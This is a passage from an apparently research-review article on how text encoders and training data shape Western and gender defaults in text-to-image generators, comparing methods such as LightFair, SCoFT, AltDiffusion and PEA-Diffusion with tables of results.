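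For each prompt, such as "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person", the researchers generated 100 pictures and repeated the evaluation five times. The scores below measure how unevenly the groups appear, so lower is better.

| Generator | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

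The improvement was smaller with 30 occupation prompts taken from LAION captions, for which the gender score of version 1.5 fell from 0.61 to 0.48. These changes are still substantial for a method that does not alter the image-generating network.

Such changes to the encoder don't reveal where the skew came from, and researchers can also change the mix by editing the generator. *LightFair* compares its encoder edit with an earlier method that edits the generator's cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the earlier method reduced the race score from 0.63 to 0.50 but increased the gender score from 0.85 to 0.90. The encoder edit worked better, but the two methods had different training objectives, so their results don't show how much each component contributes to the skew.

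The *LightFair* researchers also conclude that the generator amplifies a bias already present in the encoder. For six occupations, they asked how much closer the plain prompt was to one gender than to the other. They calculated this gap once from text vectors and once from the average vectors of generated pictures:

$$D_{\text{text}}=\big|\delta(t,t_m)-\delta(t,t_f)\big|,\qquad D_{\text{image}}=\big|\delta(v,v_m)-\delta(v,v_f)\big|.$$

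Here δ is the cosine distance, t is the text vector for an occupation, and $t_m$ and $t_f$ are the vectors for its male and female versions. The vectors v, $v_m$ and $v_f$ are the corresponding averages for pictures. The gap was larger for pictures than for text.

All of these vectors come from CLIP, but text and picture vectors may not have the same scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the male and female prompts are 0.05 apart and the plain prompt is 0.02 closer to the male one, while the male and female pictures are 0.30 apart and the plain pictures are 0.12 closer to the male ones. The gap is six times as large for the pictures, but in both cases it is 40% of the distance between male and female, so the relative lean is the same.

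Even if the skew grows inside the generator, the training images could be responsible, as the gender study by Seshadri and colleagues suggests. If those images were more skewed than CLIP's text vectors, a generator that reproduced their skew faithfully would appear to amplify the encoder's bias.

Applying the same method to weddings might also require different timing. *LightFair* uses the original encoder for the first quarter of denoising and the retrained one after that, because gender became visible only in the later steps. Clothes and faces might still change at that stage, but a church or a row of suburban houses is part of the picture's layout, which the generator determines early.

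### New pictures for an unchanged encoder

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) instead kept CLIP's text encoder fixed and retrained the image-generating network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a small set of pictures from China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria. For each country, at least five people who had lived there for five or more years contributed 20 to 30 captioned pictures each. These were their own photographs or pictures they found through Google, and covered both traditional and modern subjects. The resulting dataset, CCUB, has between 134 and 189 pictures per country.

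The researchers trained a separate version of the generator for each country. A network can easily memorise such a small set of pictures, so one part of the loss discouraged very different results for a detailed caption and a generic caption of the same picture. Another part rewarded similarity to the CCUB picture and penalised similarity to what the original Stable Diffusion drew for the same scene. This part measured similarity using features from CLIP's image encoder, so CLIP still influenced the training even though the text encoder didn't change.

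In a survey, 51 people ranked four pictures for each prompt, with 1 as the best rank. One picture came from the original model and three from versions trained with more and more of these losses. The original model's average rank was 3.07 for cultural representation and 2.98 for avoiding stereotypes, compared with 1.84 and 1.91 for the full method. The KID, a statistical distance between generated pictures and held-out CCUB pictures, fell from 40.0 to 18.3 for India but only from 25.8 to 24.4 for Mexico.

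These gains show that Stable Diffusion could draw better pictures of a named country without a new text encoder. The new pictures often looked more modern, so CLIP's vectors don't force the generator to draw the old-fashioned scenes that earlier audits found when a prompt named a country such as India.

However, the experiment can't show how well CLIP separates one country from another. Each version served only one country, so the Korean version could have learned to draw Korean scenes without using the word "Korea". The change probably didn't affect every prompt equally, because the average KID on ordinary photographs and captions from MS COCO rose only from 4.40 to 4.82.

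Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues also show pictures from the plain prompt "a photo of a person". Their retrained model produced more varied people than the original. This is the most direct sign in their work that new training pictures can change a default while the text encoder stays the same, but they give only a few examples and no measurement. They say their method is mainly meant to improve pictures of a specified culture.

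They also found that training worked best when they adjusted the network according to the first denoising step instead of a later one, and concluded that much of the cultural content forms early. *LightFair* reached the opposite conclusion about gender. This difference supports the concern that its late switch between encoders would leave much of a Western setting in place.

### Three hundred thousand Chinese pictures

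In a larger experiment with web data, *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 300,000 pictures from the Chinese part of LAION's multilingual dataset, with the captions machine-translated into English. They selected the pictures either at random or with one of three measures of how well the translated caption matched the original caption or the picture.

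The researchers tested the models on C3, a benchmark of 500 English captions about Chinese culture. They had asked GPT-4 to write captions likely to cause mistakes in a generator trained only on English data. Native Chinese speakers rated the pictures on six criteria, with higher scores for better pictures.

| Criterion | Original model | Random Chinese pictures | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
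| Requested objects present | 3.66 | 4.27 | 4.74 |
| Objects in the right place | 3.50 | 4.19 | 4.65 |
| Culturally appropriate | 3.61 | 4.22 | 4.71 |
| Visually attractive | 3.06 | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Consistent with the caption | 3.39 | 4.08 | 4.53 |
| Coherent as a whole | 3.17 | 3.96 | 4.33 |

Fine-tuning on even randomly selected Chinese pictures improved every score. But the gain in cultural appropriateness (0.61) was almost the same as the gain in visual appeal (0.59), and the largest gain was in coherence (0.79), so the extra training seems to have improved the generated pictures in general. The study has no control model fine-tuned on 300,000 pictures from other countries, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on the Chinese content.

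The captions in C3 are also long and detailed, averaging 29 words and 11 objects, compared with 10 words and 4 objects in a sample from MS COCO. A generator could do badly on C3 because it handles long descriptions poorly, regardless of the culture they describe.

Liu, Wang and colleagues say they fine-tuned "the diffusion model" but don't specify which weights, so the generator may not be the only component that changed. They may well have frozen the text encoder, as is common practice. Unlike *SCoFT*, though, their study can't count as a clean test of the generator.

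They also didn't test plain prompts such as "a garden". Under the theory, the fine-tuned model should draw Chinese gardens more often if many of the translated captions describe such gardens without calling them Chinese, and the default should change less if most of the captions name China or a Chinese city. The researchers released their data and code, so someone could check this with modest resources.

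### The missing comparison

The earlier predictions hold up best for prompts with foreign text. Retraining the encoder removed the effect of foreign letters and, in *PAMUK-BENCH*, improved concept coverage in Arabic and Hindi.

The theory predicted that, for plain English prompts, a different encoder would hardly change the Western share if researchers retrained the generator on the same captioned pictures. *LightFair* had large effects but doesn't contradict this, because it deliberately moved the encoder's vectors without letting the generator adapt to them. Only the few portraits in *SCoFT* support the prediction that the default would follow new training pictures. The case for blaming the training data rests more on the theory and on the gender study by Seshadri and colleagues than on any experiment with cultural defaults.

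No published study appears to have trained the same generator on identical pictures with two different encoders and then measured which cultures' homes or weddings it drew from plain prompts. The closest is Ventura and colleagues' test of the Llama 2 hybrid, which wasn't fully controlled and didn't report results for plain prompts separately.

Researchers have already used the necessary design for other purposes. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trained several generators with Stable Diffusion's architecture on the same 46 million pictures, changing only the text encoder and a small layer that adapts its vectors. The encoders included CLIP, T5-XXL and the language model Mistral. Each generator trained for 800,000 steps with 2,048 pictures per step, or about 36 passes through the data. The paper compares how well the models follow complex prompts,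 such as those with negation, but researchers could also test the same models for Western defaults by generating a few hundred pictures of weddings.

Two other studies compared encoders and found different ones to be best. In *DiT-Air* (2025), CLIP did better than T5 and a large language model on most measures, although the language model did best on GenEval, which tests how well images follow prompts. In *i1* (2026), the language model T5Gemma outperformed CLIP-style encoders. The general ranking evidently depends on the rest of the system, so a cultural comparison would also need more than one kind of generator.

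It would also be useful to test an encoder with no cultural associations. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studies how generators place objects relative to each other, includes such a control. It replaces the T5 encoder with a table that assigns each token a fixed random vector, scaled to match the typical size of T5's vectors. If a generator trained with this table still drew mostly Western weddings, the captioned pictures it was trained on would be enough to explain that default. If training the same generator with CLIP instead led to many more Western weddings, the difference would be evidence that the encoder also contributes.

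The decoder-only study used 46 million pictures whose captions a language-model system had rewritten in more detail. If few of these captions are as bare as "a wedding", the generators have few direct examples of what to draw for a plain prompt, and the result may not apply to Stable Diffusion, which learned from the original captions. Training one set of generators on the rewritten captions and another on the originals would show whether the difference matters.

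Even then, the comparison would measure only CLIP's effect as a text encoder, because all the generators would be trained on LAION pictures that CLIP had filtered. To measure the filter's effect too, researchers would have to repeat the training on pictures collected without a CLIP filter.

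## Generators built on multilingual CLIP encoders

Developers have built generators that accept prompts in more languages in two ways. In distillation, a new text encoder learns to give a translated caption the same vector that CLIP gives the English original. The other method is to train on pictures with captions that people wrote in the target language. Because distillation takes all its targets from English CLIP, it could carry the Western default into every language it adds.

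### What distillation copies

Let E be CLIP's text encoder and E′ the new one. For English captions e and their translations f, distillation minimises

$$L=\mathrm{mean}_{(e,f)}\,\lVert E(e)-E'(f)\rVert^2 .$$

No pictures appear in this loss. Let $y_{en}$ be "wedding" and $y_{zh}$ be 婚礼, the Chinese word for it. If training reduces the loss for this pair to zero, then

$$E'(y_{zh})=E(y_{en})\quad\Rightarrow\quad p(x\mid E'(y_{zh}))=p(x\mid E(y_{en})).$$

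The generator must therefore produce the same mix of weddings for "wedding" and 婚礼. If 80% of its pictures for the English word are Western, 80% of those for the Chinese word will be too.

Training the generator on Chinese pictures afterwards would not separate the two words. As with any merged captions, the many pictures with the English caption would outweigh the few with the Chinese one.

In practice, encoders never reach zero loss. Some are also trained to match only one summary vector per caption across languages, although Stable Diffusion uses a vector for every token. The other vectors can then differ between languages even when the summary vectors are identical, and a generator trained on native-language captions can learn to use those differences.

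### AltCLIP and AltDiffusion

In *AltCLIP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) replaced CLIP's text encoder with XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in many languages. They distilled it from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model by matching one summary vector per caption. The Chinese-English version used 36 million text pairs, mostly machine-translated captions. They also trained the new encoder to reproduce CLIP's vectors for English captions. In an ablation without this step, ImageNet accuracy with English labels fell from over 50% to 15.5%.

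They then trained the text encoder on two million pictures with Chinese or English captions. The table compares the result with OpenAI's CLIP and with Chinese CLIP, which other researchers had trained on native Chinese captions.

| Model | ImageNet, English labels | ImageNet, Chinese labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 75.5% | 1.9% |
| Chinese CLIP | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| AltCLIP after distillation | 74.7% | 58.2% |
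| AltCLIP after training on pictures | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Distillation accounted for nearly all of AltCLIP's ability in Chinese, and training on captioned pictures added only 1.4 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet score is weak evidence of how well the model handles Chinese subjects, however, because the photographs come mostly from Western countries and the Chinese labels are translations.

Chen and colleagues also connected the encoder to Stable Diffusion 1.4, retraining only the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. This early version of AltDiffusion produced very similar pictures for an English prompt and its Chinese translation, as expected from the zero-loss argument. But when the researchers gave a nine-language version translations of a prompt for a line drawing of a girl dressed as an astronaut, using the same starting noise each time, the pictures reflected cultural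 differences "to some extent". That version's encoder was trained on 100 million multilingual captioned pictures instead of two million, which may have restored some differences between languages. Both observations are based on a few examples.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AltDiffusion*, extended the system to 18 languages and combined the two routes. They distilled a new encoder from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, froze it, and trained the image-generating network of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures with their original captions, taken from the English part of LAION-5B and 1.8 billion pairs in its multilingual part. At first they adjusted only the network's keys and values. Later they trained the whole network on pictures that LAION's aesthetic predictor had scored above seven out of ten.

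AltDiffusion's test of cultural concepts used 50 prompts per language about paintings, literature, festivals, food, clothes and landmarks. Three people per language compared its pictures with those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which received an English machine translation of each prompt. Such a translation might turn the name of the painter Qi Baishi into "white stone". With ties counted as half a win, AltDiffusion won 77% of comparisons in Chinese and 76% in Japanese, but only 52% in Hindi and 51% in Turkish. The last two results are too close to 50% to show a difference with so few prompts.

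On general captions, AltDiffusion's images also had higher similarity to the text than Stable Diffusion's in every language. The gap was 0.033 in both Chinese and English. Stable Diffusion needed no translation for English, so avoiding translation errors can't be the only reason for AltDiffusion's higher scores.

Those tests measure concept coverage, and the cultural prompts already ask for particular local things. In an example closer to a plain prompt, Ye and colleagues translated "boy portrait with sunglasses" into several languages and kept the starting noise fixed. They describe the boy's features as European-American for the English prompt and Asian for the Chinese one. Distillation therefore didn't remove the language cue completely, but one published example isn't enough to tell how often it appears.

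### Matching the output instead of the text vectors

In *PEA-Diffusion*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023) placed a small adapter between a CLIP-type encoder trained for the target language and Stable Diffusion's image-generating network, keeping both networks frozen. The adapter had six million parameters, about 0.2% of the total in the version based on Stable Diffusion XL.

It learned by making the generator respond to a translated caption as the original system responds to the English one. With ε and ε′ for the noise estimates of the original and adapted systems, and $g_l$ and $g'_l$ for their normalised internal features at layer l, the loss is

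$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\epsilon(e)-\epsilon'(f)\rVert^2+0.1\sum_l\lVert g_l(e)-g'_l(f)\rVert^2\Big].$$

At zero loss, the English and Chinese prompts give the same noise estimate at every step, even if their text vectors differ, so they produce the same picture from the same starting noise. The method therefore copies the English default, as AltCLIP's distillation does, but at a later point in the system.

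With such a small adapter, matching the output worked much better than matching text vectors. Output matching scored 1.02 on ImageReward, where higher is better, and text-vector matching scored −0.99. Ma and colleagues put training at 1,600 GPU-hours, compared with nearly 30,000 for AltDiffusion.

For captions about Chinese culture, they dropped this loss and trained the adapter on the original pictures, because English translations can be misleading. For instance, the dish *hongshao shizi tou* may be translated as "braised lion head". They used the same approach for Russian, Japanese, Italian and Korean.

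More than ten annotators judged 2,000 pictures from 400 prompts. For prompts about culturally specific things, PEA-Diffusion succeeded 49.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% when the generator received a Google translation. For general prompts, the rates were 80.9% and 81.8%, respectively. The image-generating network was the same throughout, so it must already have been able to draw many of the things it failed to draw from translated prompts.

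An ablation gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers trained one adapter only on general captions, which a captioning model wrote in English and a translation tool put into Chinese. They found no captions about Chinese culture in a sample of 500. With this adapter, images for Chinese cultural prompts still scored 0.246, slightly above the 0.238 for translated prompts, while the full method scored 0.261. Chinese CLIP both encoded the prompts and scored the images, so the scores may favour the adapted systems.

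### Learning from native captions

Taiyi, a Chinese project, trained its CLIP model on native Chinese data. Chen and colleagues put the training set at 123 million captioned pictures. Ma and colleagues report that Taiyi's developers built its bilingual generator by starting with a Chinese CLIP encoder and training only that encoder.

In theory, such training can change a default without changing the image-generating network. The encoder learns to map 婚礼 ("wedding") to vectors that make the fixed generator produce images like those captioned with the word. If those images show Chinese ceremonies, the learned vectors may be closer to those for "a Chinese wedding" than to those for "a wedding". The Chinese word would then produce more Chinese weddings, while the English word could keep its Western default.

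Ye and colleagues compared AltDiffusion with two generators adapted to a single language. On their set of general captions, the results were as follows.

| Prompt language | Generator | FID (lower is better) | Similarity to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Taiyi, Chinese version | 20.72 | 0.276 |
| Chinese | AltDiffusion | 20.32 | 0.350 |
| Japanese | Japanese Stable Diffusion | 22.78 | 0.278 |
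| Japanese | AltDiffusion | 18.90 | 0.356 |

AltDiffusion had better scores, but it also learned from billions of native captions, so the table doesn't compare translated with native training. Neither measure shows which cultures' homes or weddings the generators drew. A generator could illustrate every Chinese caption with a recognisable American scene and still score high on similarity to the text.

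Training a whole generator on native data gives developers the most control over its default. The Chinese model ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 was trained this way, and Ma and colleagues say it reflects Chinese cultural elements well. They also say that this approach is too expensive for many research groups and that tools made for Stable Diffusion don't work with such a model unless retrained.

### Cultural knowledge that plain prompts don't use

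Shi and colleagues, who ran the 15-language comparison described earlier, also examined why AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion produced so few recognisably local pictures from plain prompts. They concluded that both generators contain the necessary cultural knowledge, but that plain prompts activate it too weakly. They used 70% of their 7,932 captioned photographs for training, 20% for testing and 10% for examining the models.

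They first looked for the layer of the text encoder in which the words naming a culture interacted most strongly with the noun. This was layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activity into many features of which only a few are active at once. For each feature m, they multiplied how often it was active, f(m), by its average strength when active, μ(m):

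$$\mathrm{score}(m)=f(m)\,\mu(m).$$

They kept the features with the highest scores for prompts that named a culture and discarded those that were also prominent for plain prompts. They call the remaining features culture-sensitive neurons. Each culture had only a few of these neurons, which differed from culture to culture.

The researchers tried two remedies for plain prompts. The simpler one multiplies the selected features by a constant during generation and doesn't require retraining the generator. The other adds a small module to the same layer and trains it until the output for a plain caption resembles the matching photograph. They also masked features in prompts that named the culture, to see whether the pictures lost their local character. The table gives the percentage of pictures that machine judges matched to the right region.

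| Prompt and change to the encoder | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no change | 23.05 | 21.65 |
| Plain, selected features amplified | 30.06 | 33.91 |
| Plain, added module trained | 32.66 | 36.63 |
| Culture named, no change | 44.39 | 35.62 |
| Culture named, selected features masked | 12.04 | 7.65 |
| Culture named, random features masked | 42.45 | 33.04 |

The judges seem adequate for the task. When they had to pick which of four real photographs matched a culture, they were right 91.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for 30 experts. The gains depended on choosing the right features, since amplifying random ones slightly lowered both generators' scores. In a separate study, 50 participants preferred the improved pictures to those of the other generators.

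The rise from plain to marked prompts is good evidence that the generators have learned more than their pictures from plain prompts show, but it doesn't establish that they have learned enough. Even when the prompt named the culture, the judges failed to recognise the region in 56% of AltDiffusion's pictures and 64% of PEA-Diffusion's. Some of the objects in those pictures may look much the same everywhere, but for others the generator may not have learned the local form.

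Masking is less informative than the large drop suggests. The researchers had selected the features because they responded to words such as "Chinese-style", so masking them is much like deleting those words. But masking lowered PEA-Diffusion's score to 7.65, far below the 21.65 for plain prompts and close to the 6.7 expected from guessing. It must therefore have done more than remove the culture's name, and it may have damaged the pictures in general. Shi and colleagues do not report whether the masked pictures still showed the requested object. Their random control is also weak, because most features are inactive at any moment and masking an inactive feature changes nothing. Masking equally active features unrelated to culture would have been a fairer comparison.

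A further demonstration supports their claim more directly. They amplified the features for China, Japan, Italy, Germany or Ukraine while keeping the same neutral English prompt and the same noise. The pictures took on visibly different styles although no weights had changed, so both generators could evidently draw those styles without the prompt naming them. They present example pictures as evidence and report no score.

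But the researchers had to choose which country's features to amplify, and in the main test they based that choice on the prompt's language. This supplies much the same information as adding "Japanese" to the prompt, which may be why amplification brought PEA-Diffusion to 33.91, almost the same score as naming the culture did. "Inactive" knowledge could mean that the generator has learned what Japanese houses look like but has not learned to associate them with a plain prompt in Japanese.

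The trained module's results could also reflect new knowledge learned from its training set of about 5,500 local photographs. But the image-generating network stayed frozen, so the module could only steer it towards images it could already produce. On 100 captions from outside the dataset, the module raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15 to 35 and AltDiffusion's from 15 to 32. Amplification raised their scores by only seven and five points, respectively, which could be due to chance with so few captions.

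Shi and colleagues describe the claim as a hypothesis with several kinds of support, and don't say they have shown what individual features cause. Based on their results and those of PEA-Diffusion, the generators can probably draw more local detail than plain prompts elicit. How much more is unknown, and it probably varies by culture.

### Fewer stereotypes, but an English default

Distillation may explain why AltDiffusion's Surface-over-Semantics score was positive, and why its errors for translated concepts tended towards American or German style. If distillation moves an Arabic caption close to its English translation, the generator loses the signal that might otherwise have led it to draw a desert, and uses whatever default it has for the English caption.

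On this account, the same training step, distillation, removes stereotypes and introduces the English default. This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have measured both effects before and after that step. It is consistent with association tests by Struppek and colleagues, in which a multilingual CLIP showed no significant link between scripts and cultures.

Other evidence is less consistent with the distillation explanation. With plain prompts, AltDiffusion's pictures were recognisably local almost as often as those of Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose developers did not align its encoders across languages. Something other than distillation must keep local detail out of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, and it could affect AltDiffusion too. Ye and colleagues also trained AltDiffusion's image-generating network on pictures selected by an aesthetic predictor, which may be culturally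 biased.

To test this directly, researchers could adapt the generator to a distilled encoder using only English captions, then prompt it for "a wedding" in all 18 languages. If the inference is right, the Western share should be nearly the same in each language, and stereotyped scenery should be rare. They could repeat the test after training on native captions. Any fall in the Western share for Chinese prompts would show how much of the language signal had survived distillation. Adding a named culture to the same prompts would show whether the stereotypes had returned.

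*When Cultures Meet* (2025) describes AltDiffusion as one of the very few open generators that accept many languages, which is why so much of the evidence comes from it.

### Newer multilingual encoders

Multilingual encoders have improved since AltDiffusion used XLM-R, but large gaps between languages remain. In *MultiInpaintCOCO*, Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) tested several encoders, including SigLIP 2 (2025), a relative of CLIP. Their benchmark has 953 examples in 14 languages. Each example has an MS COCO photograph, an edited copy with one object changed, and a caption for each picture. In one example, a man feeds an elephant in the original and a giraffe in the edited copy. Native speakers corrected the machine-translated captions.

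An encoder passes an example only if it picks the right caption for both pictures and the right picture for both captions. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of picture i to caption j, where 1 is the original and 2 the edited version. The condition is then

$$\min(s_{11},s_{22})>\max(s_{12},s_{21}).$$

The table gives the percentage of examples that each model passed. Random similarities would pass one example in six. MEXMA-SigLIP 2 combines SigLIP's image encoder with a different multilingual text encoder. NLLB-SigLIP is a version of the first SigLIP trained on about 200 languages.

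| Model | English | German | Hindi | Japanese | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, SO400M | 70.5 | 70.5 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 42.7 |
| SigLIP 2, Giant | 68.4 | 67.9 | 57.3 | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| NLLB-SigLIP, Large | 69.9 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 44.3 |
| MEXMA-SigLIP 2 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 65.7 |

SigLIP 2's deficits in Hindi, Japanese and Azerbaijani clearly exceed the margin of error of about three points. Making the model larger didn't help. However, MEXMA-SigLIP 2 did almost as well in Azerbaijani as in English, so a better text encoder can close most of the gap without a new source of pictures for each language. In the *PAMUK-BENCH* experiments, retraining text encoders also greatly improved results for Arabic and Hindi prompts.

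Across languages, the best predictor of accuracy was the amount of text on the web (an average rank correlation of 0.56). Similarity to English was a somewhat weaker predictor (0.46). Most of the models that Manea and colleagues tested, which also included vision-language models, had another bias towards English. They tended to choose a wrong caption in English over a correct one in another language. Even a model that understands both languages may therefore not treat their captions equally.

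This benchmark almost entirely tests language. Its photographs come from MS COCO, so high accuracy in Hindi shows that an encoder can distinguish a giraffe from an elephant in a Hindi caption, but not that it can recognise an Indian kitchen. The benchmark also does not test image generation.

The effect of these encoders on the Western default is therefore an open question. The audits by Seo, Holtermann, Shi and their colleagues included no generator known to encode prompts with SigLIP 2 or Meta CLIP 2, another recent multilingual model. Both would be useful to test because they were trained on captioned pictures in many languages, not only to copy English CLIP. That training could place 婚礼 ("wedding") near pictures of Chinese weddings in the embedding space, but a generator would still need to have learned to draw such weddings from those embeddings.

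## Generators that read prompts with T5 or a large language model

Other developers have moved from CLIP-type encoders towards models trained only or mainly on text. Imagen and PixArt-Sigma encode prompts with T5, a language model that Google introduced in 2019. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine T5 with CLIP, and Lumina-Image 2.0 uses a small version of Google's Gemma 2, according to *oboro* (2025). If CLIP's text encoder were the main cause of the Western default, generators without it should show less of that default. But the comparison is hard to interpret because T5 also learned from English text and these generators differ from older ones in many ways besides the encoder.

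### What a text-only encoder learns

T5's training used no pictures. Its developers removed words from web pages and trained the model to restore them, as *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes. With $\tilde x$ for the damaged text and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the missing tokens, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\tilde x).$$

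T5 is trained to predict missing words, so for "The bride wore a ___ dress" it learns to give a high probability to whatever usually fills the gap. If that is "white", T5 can learn a Western association from text alone. T5 also learns to use word order and negation, because they help predict missing words. CLIP can ignore them when they don't help match a caption to its picture.

T5 has an encoder, which reads text with words removed, and a decoder, which writes the missing words. Image generators use only the encoder. Models such as Gemma 2 and Mistral have only a decoder, which learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Qwen-Image uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

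These encoders are also larger and accept longer prompts. T5 was trained on sequences of 512 tokens, whereas CLIP accepts at most 77. A detailed description of a Yoruba ceremony might therefore fit in T5 but not CLIP. The extra length makes no difference to a plain prompt such as "a wedding".

### T5's English training text

Replacing CLIP with T5 doesn't remove the dominance of English. T5 learned from C4, about 750 GB of text from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot of the web. C4's developers kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. As a result, 99.67% of C4's documents are in English, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), compared with 95.90% for the English part of LAION's dataset. English was the main language of only about 45% of documents in the Common Crawl releases that *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) covers.

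The pages also came disproportionately from the United States. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) located the servers of 175,000 pages from C4 and found that 51.3% were in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria. All four countries have tens of millions of English speakers, so the language filter can't explain the whole imbalance. Some of it may be a measurement artefact, since a Nigerian website may use an American server.

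Dodge and colleagues also found that in paragraphs of the text that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of sentiment words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, showed a preference in the same direction. This is evidence that a text-only model can pick up associations with ethnic groups, but the researchers didn't test whether these associations affect pictures.

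T5's vocabulary is a further limitation. Its developers made sure that its 32,000 word pieces covered German, French and Romanian because they wanted to test translation from English into those languages. They didn't do the same for Arabic or Hindi, which may be why *PAMUK-BENCH* converted prompts in those languages into Latin letters for PixArt-Sigma. Having the right word pieces isn't enough, though, since PixArt-Sigma scored lower in Romanian than in Danish. Google also developed a multilingual version of T5, described in *mT5* (2020), but Imagen, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use the English one.

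### Imagen's comparison of T5 and CLIP

Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) published the best-known comparison of the two encoders in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They trained small versions of Imagen with different frozen encoders, including T5-XXL and CLIP ViT-L/14. These two did about equally well in FID and CLIP score on everyday captions from MS COCO.

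The researchers then trained larger versions and tested them on DrawBench, a set of about 200 harder prompts in 11 categories. For each category, 25 people compared sets of eight pictures from the two models. They preferred the pictures from the T5 model in all 11 categories, especially for how well they matched the prompts.

DrawBench tests colours, counting, positions, rare words and text inside pictures, with prompts such as "A black apple and a green backpack". It doesn't test which cultures' homes or weddings a generator draws. The comparison is good evidence that T5-XXL helped Imagen follow complicated English prompts, although some of the benefit may have come from its size. T5-XXL's encoder has about 4.6 billion parameters, compared with 354 million for the text encoder of CLIP ViT-H/14, a larger model than the CLIP used in this test.

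Saharia and colleagues also made a preliminary check of Imagen's social biases. They found that it tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting professions. They also noticed cultural biases in its pictures of activities, events and objects. These observations fit the American-looking churches that the South Asian focus groups saw in Imagen's pictures. But Saharia and colleagues gave no figures and reported no equivalent check of the version with CLIP, so T5 could have weakened or strengthened the biases.

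CLIP also influenced Imagen through its training data. About 400 million of Imagen's 860 million image-text pairs came from LAION-400M, which LAION had filtered with CLIP. All of the training images had English captions.

### Later encoder swaps

The more recent *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* reports a controlled comparison of 12 encoders. Researchers used them to train 27 generators, then asked GPT-4o how well the pictures matched 1,600 prompts. A selection of the average scores shows how much the results depend on which layers of the encoder supply the vectors.

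| Encoder | Layers used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | Last | 0.622 |
| T5-XXL | Last | 0.741 |
| Mistral-7B | First | 0.375 |
| Mistral-7B | 15th | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | Last | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B | Normalised average of all | 0.769 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | Normalised average of all | 0.789 |

Mistral did worse than T5 when the generator used Mistral's last layer, but better when it used an average of all Mistral's layers. Two generators with the same language model can therefore receive quite different information about a prompt. Guidance strength also strongly affected the scores, possibly more than the choice of encoder, so the researchers fixed it at 7.0 for every model.

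In *i1*, T5Gemma outperformed CLIP-style encoders, the Qwen3 language models and their vision-language versions. Both comparisons concern general performance. No controlled encoder-swap study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report cultural or geographic results.

### Comparing finished generators

Without a controlled test, the evidence comes from audits that happen to include generators with different encoders. *Exposing Blindspots*, the broadest of these for plain English prompts, found the same lean toward modern depictions in both Qwen-Image and generators that combine CLIP with T5.

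The audit can't rank the encoders by how American their defaults are, because it averages the similarity between plain and American pictures over all five generators. Seo and colleagues also clustered each generator's pictures separately, so two generators' similarity scores could differ partly because their clusters differ.

In the 15-language test by Shi and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev differed by about 10 points in their share of recognisably local pictures, although both combine CLIP with T5. That is almost twice the difference between FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, which uses only CLIP. Something other than the type of encoder must have a large effect on these scores.

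The evidence on Kandinsky 3, which uses the language model Flan-UL2, comes from prompts that name a culture, so it doesn't measure the default for a plain prompt. On those prompts, its pictures followed the meaning and the language of the prompt about equally. *CuRe* includes both older generators that use only CLIP and newer ones that add T5, but it doesn't measure that default either, because its 300 test subjects are specific cultural artefacts.

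Several other differences prevent these audits from isolating the encoder:

- **Training pictures and captions.** Developers use different datasets, many of them proprietary.
- **The generator itself.** The networks differ in size and design, and some developers fine-tune them on pictures chosen for their looks.
- **Sampling.** Different guidance settings can change how often a generator draws the most common kind of picture.
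- **Use of the encoder.** Developers choose different layers and may combine several encoders.
- **Text added to the prompt.** Some systems rewrite the user's words in a separate step, as *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* describes, and some give the encoder standing instructions.

The audits therefore can't establish whether CLIP strengthens the Western default in the generators that still use it.

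### System prompts and who is drawn

Many generators with language-model encoders put standing instructions, called system prompts, before the user's words. These instructions can affect the picture even if no one rewrites the user's prompt. In a model that processes text from left to right, each token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so changing the instructions can change the vector for "botanist".

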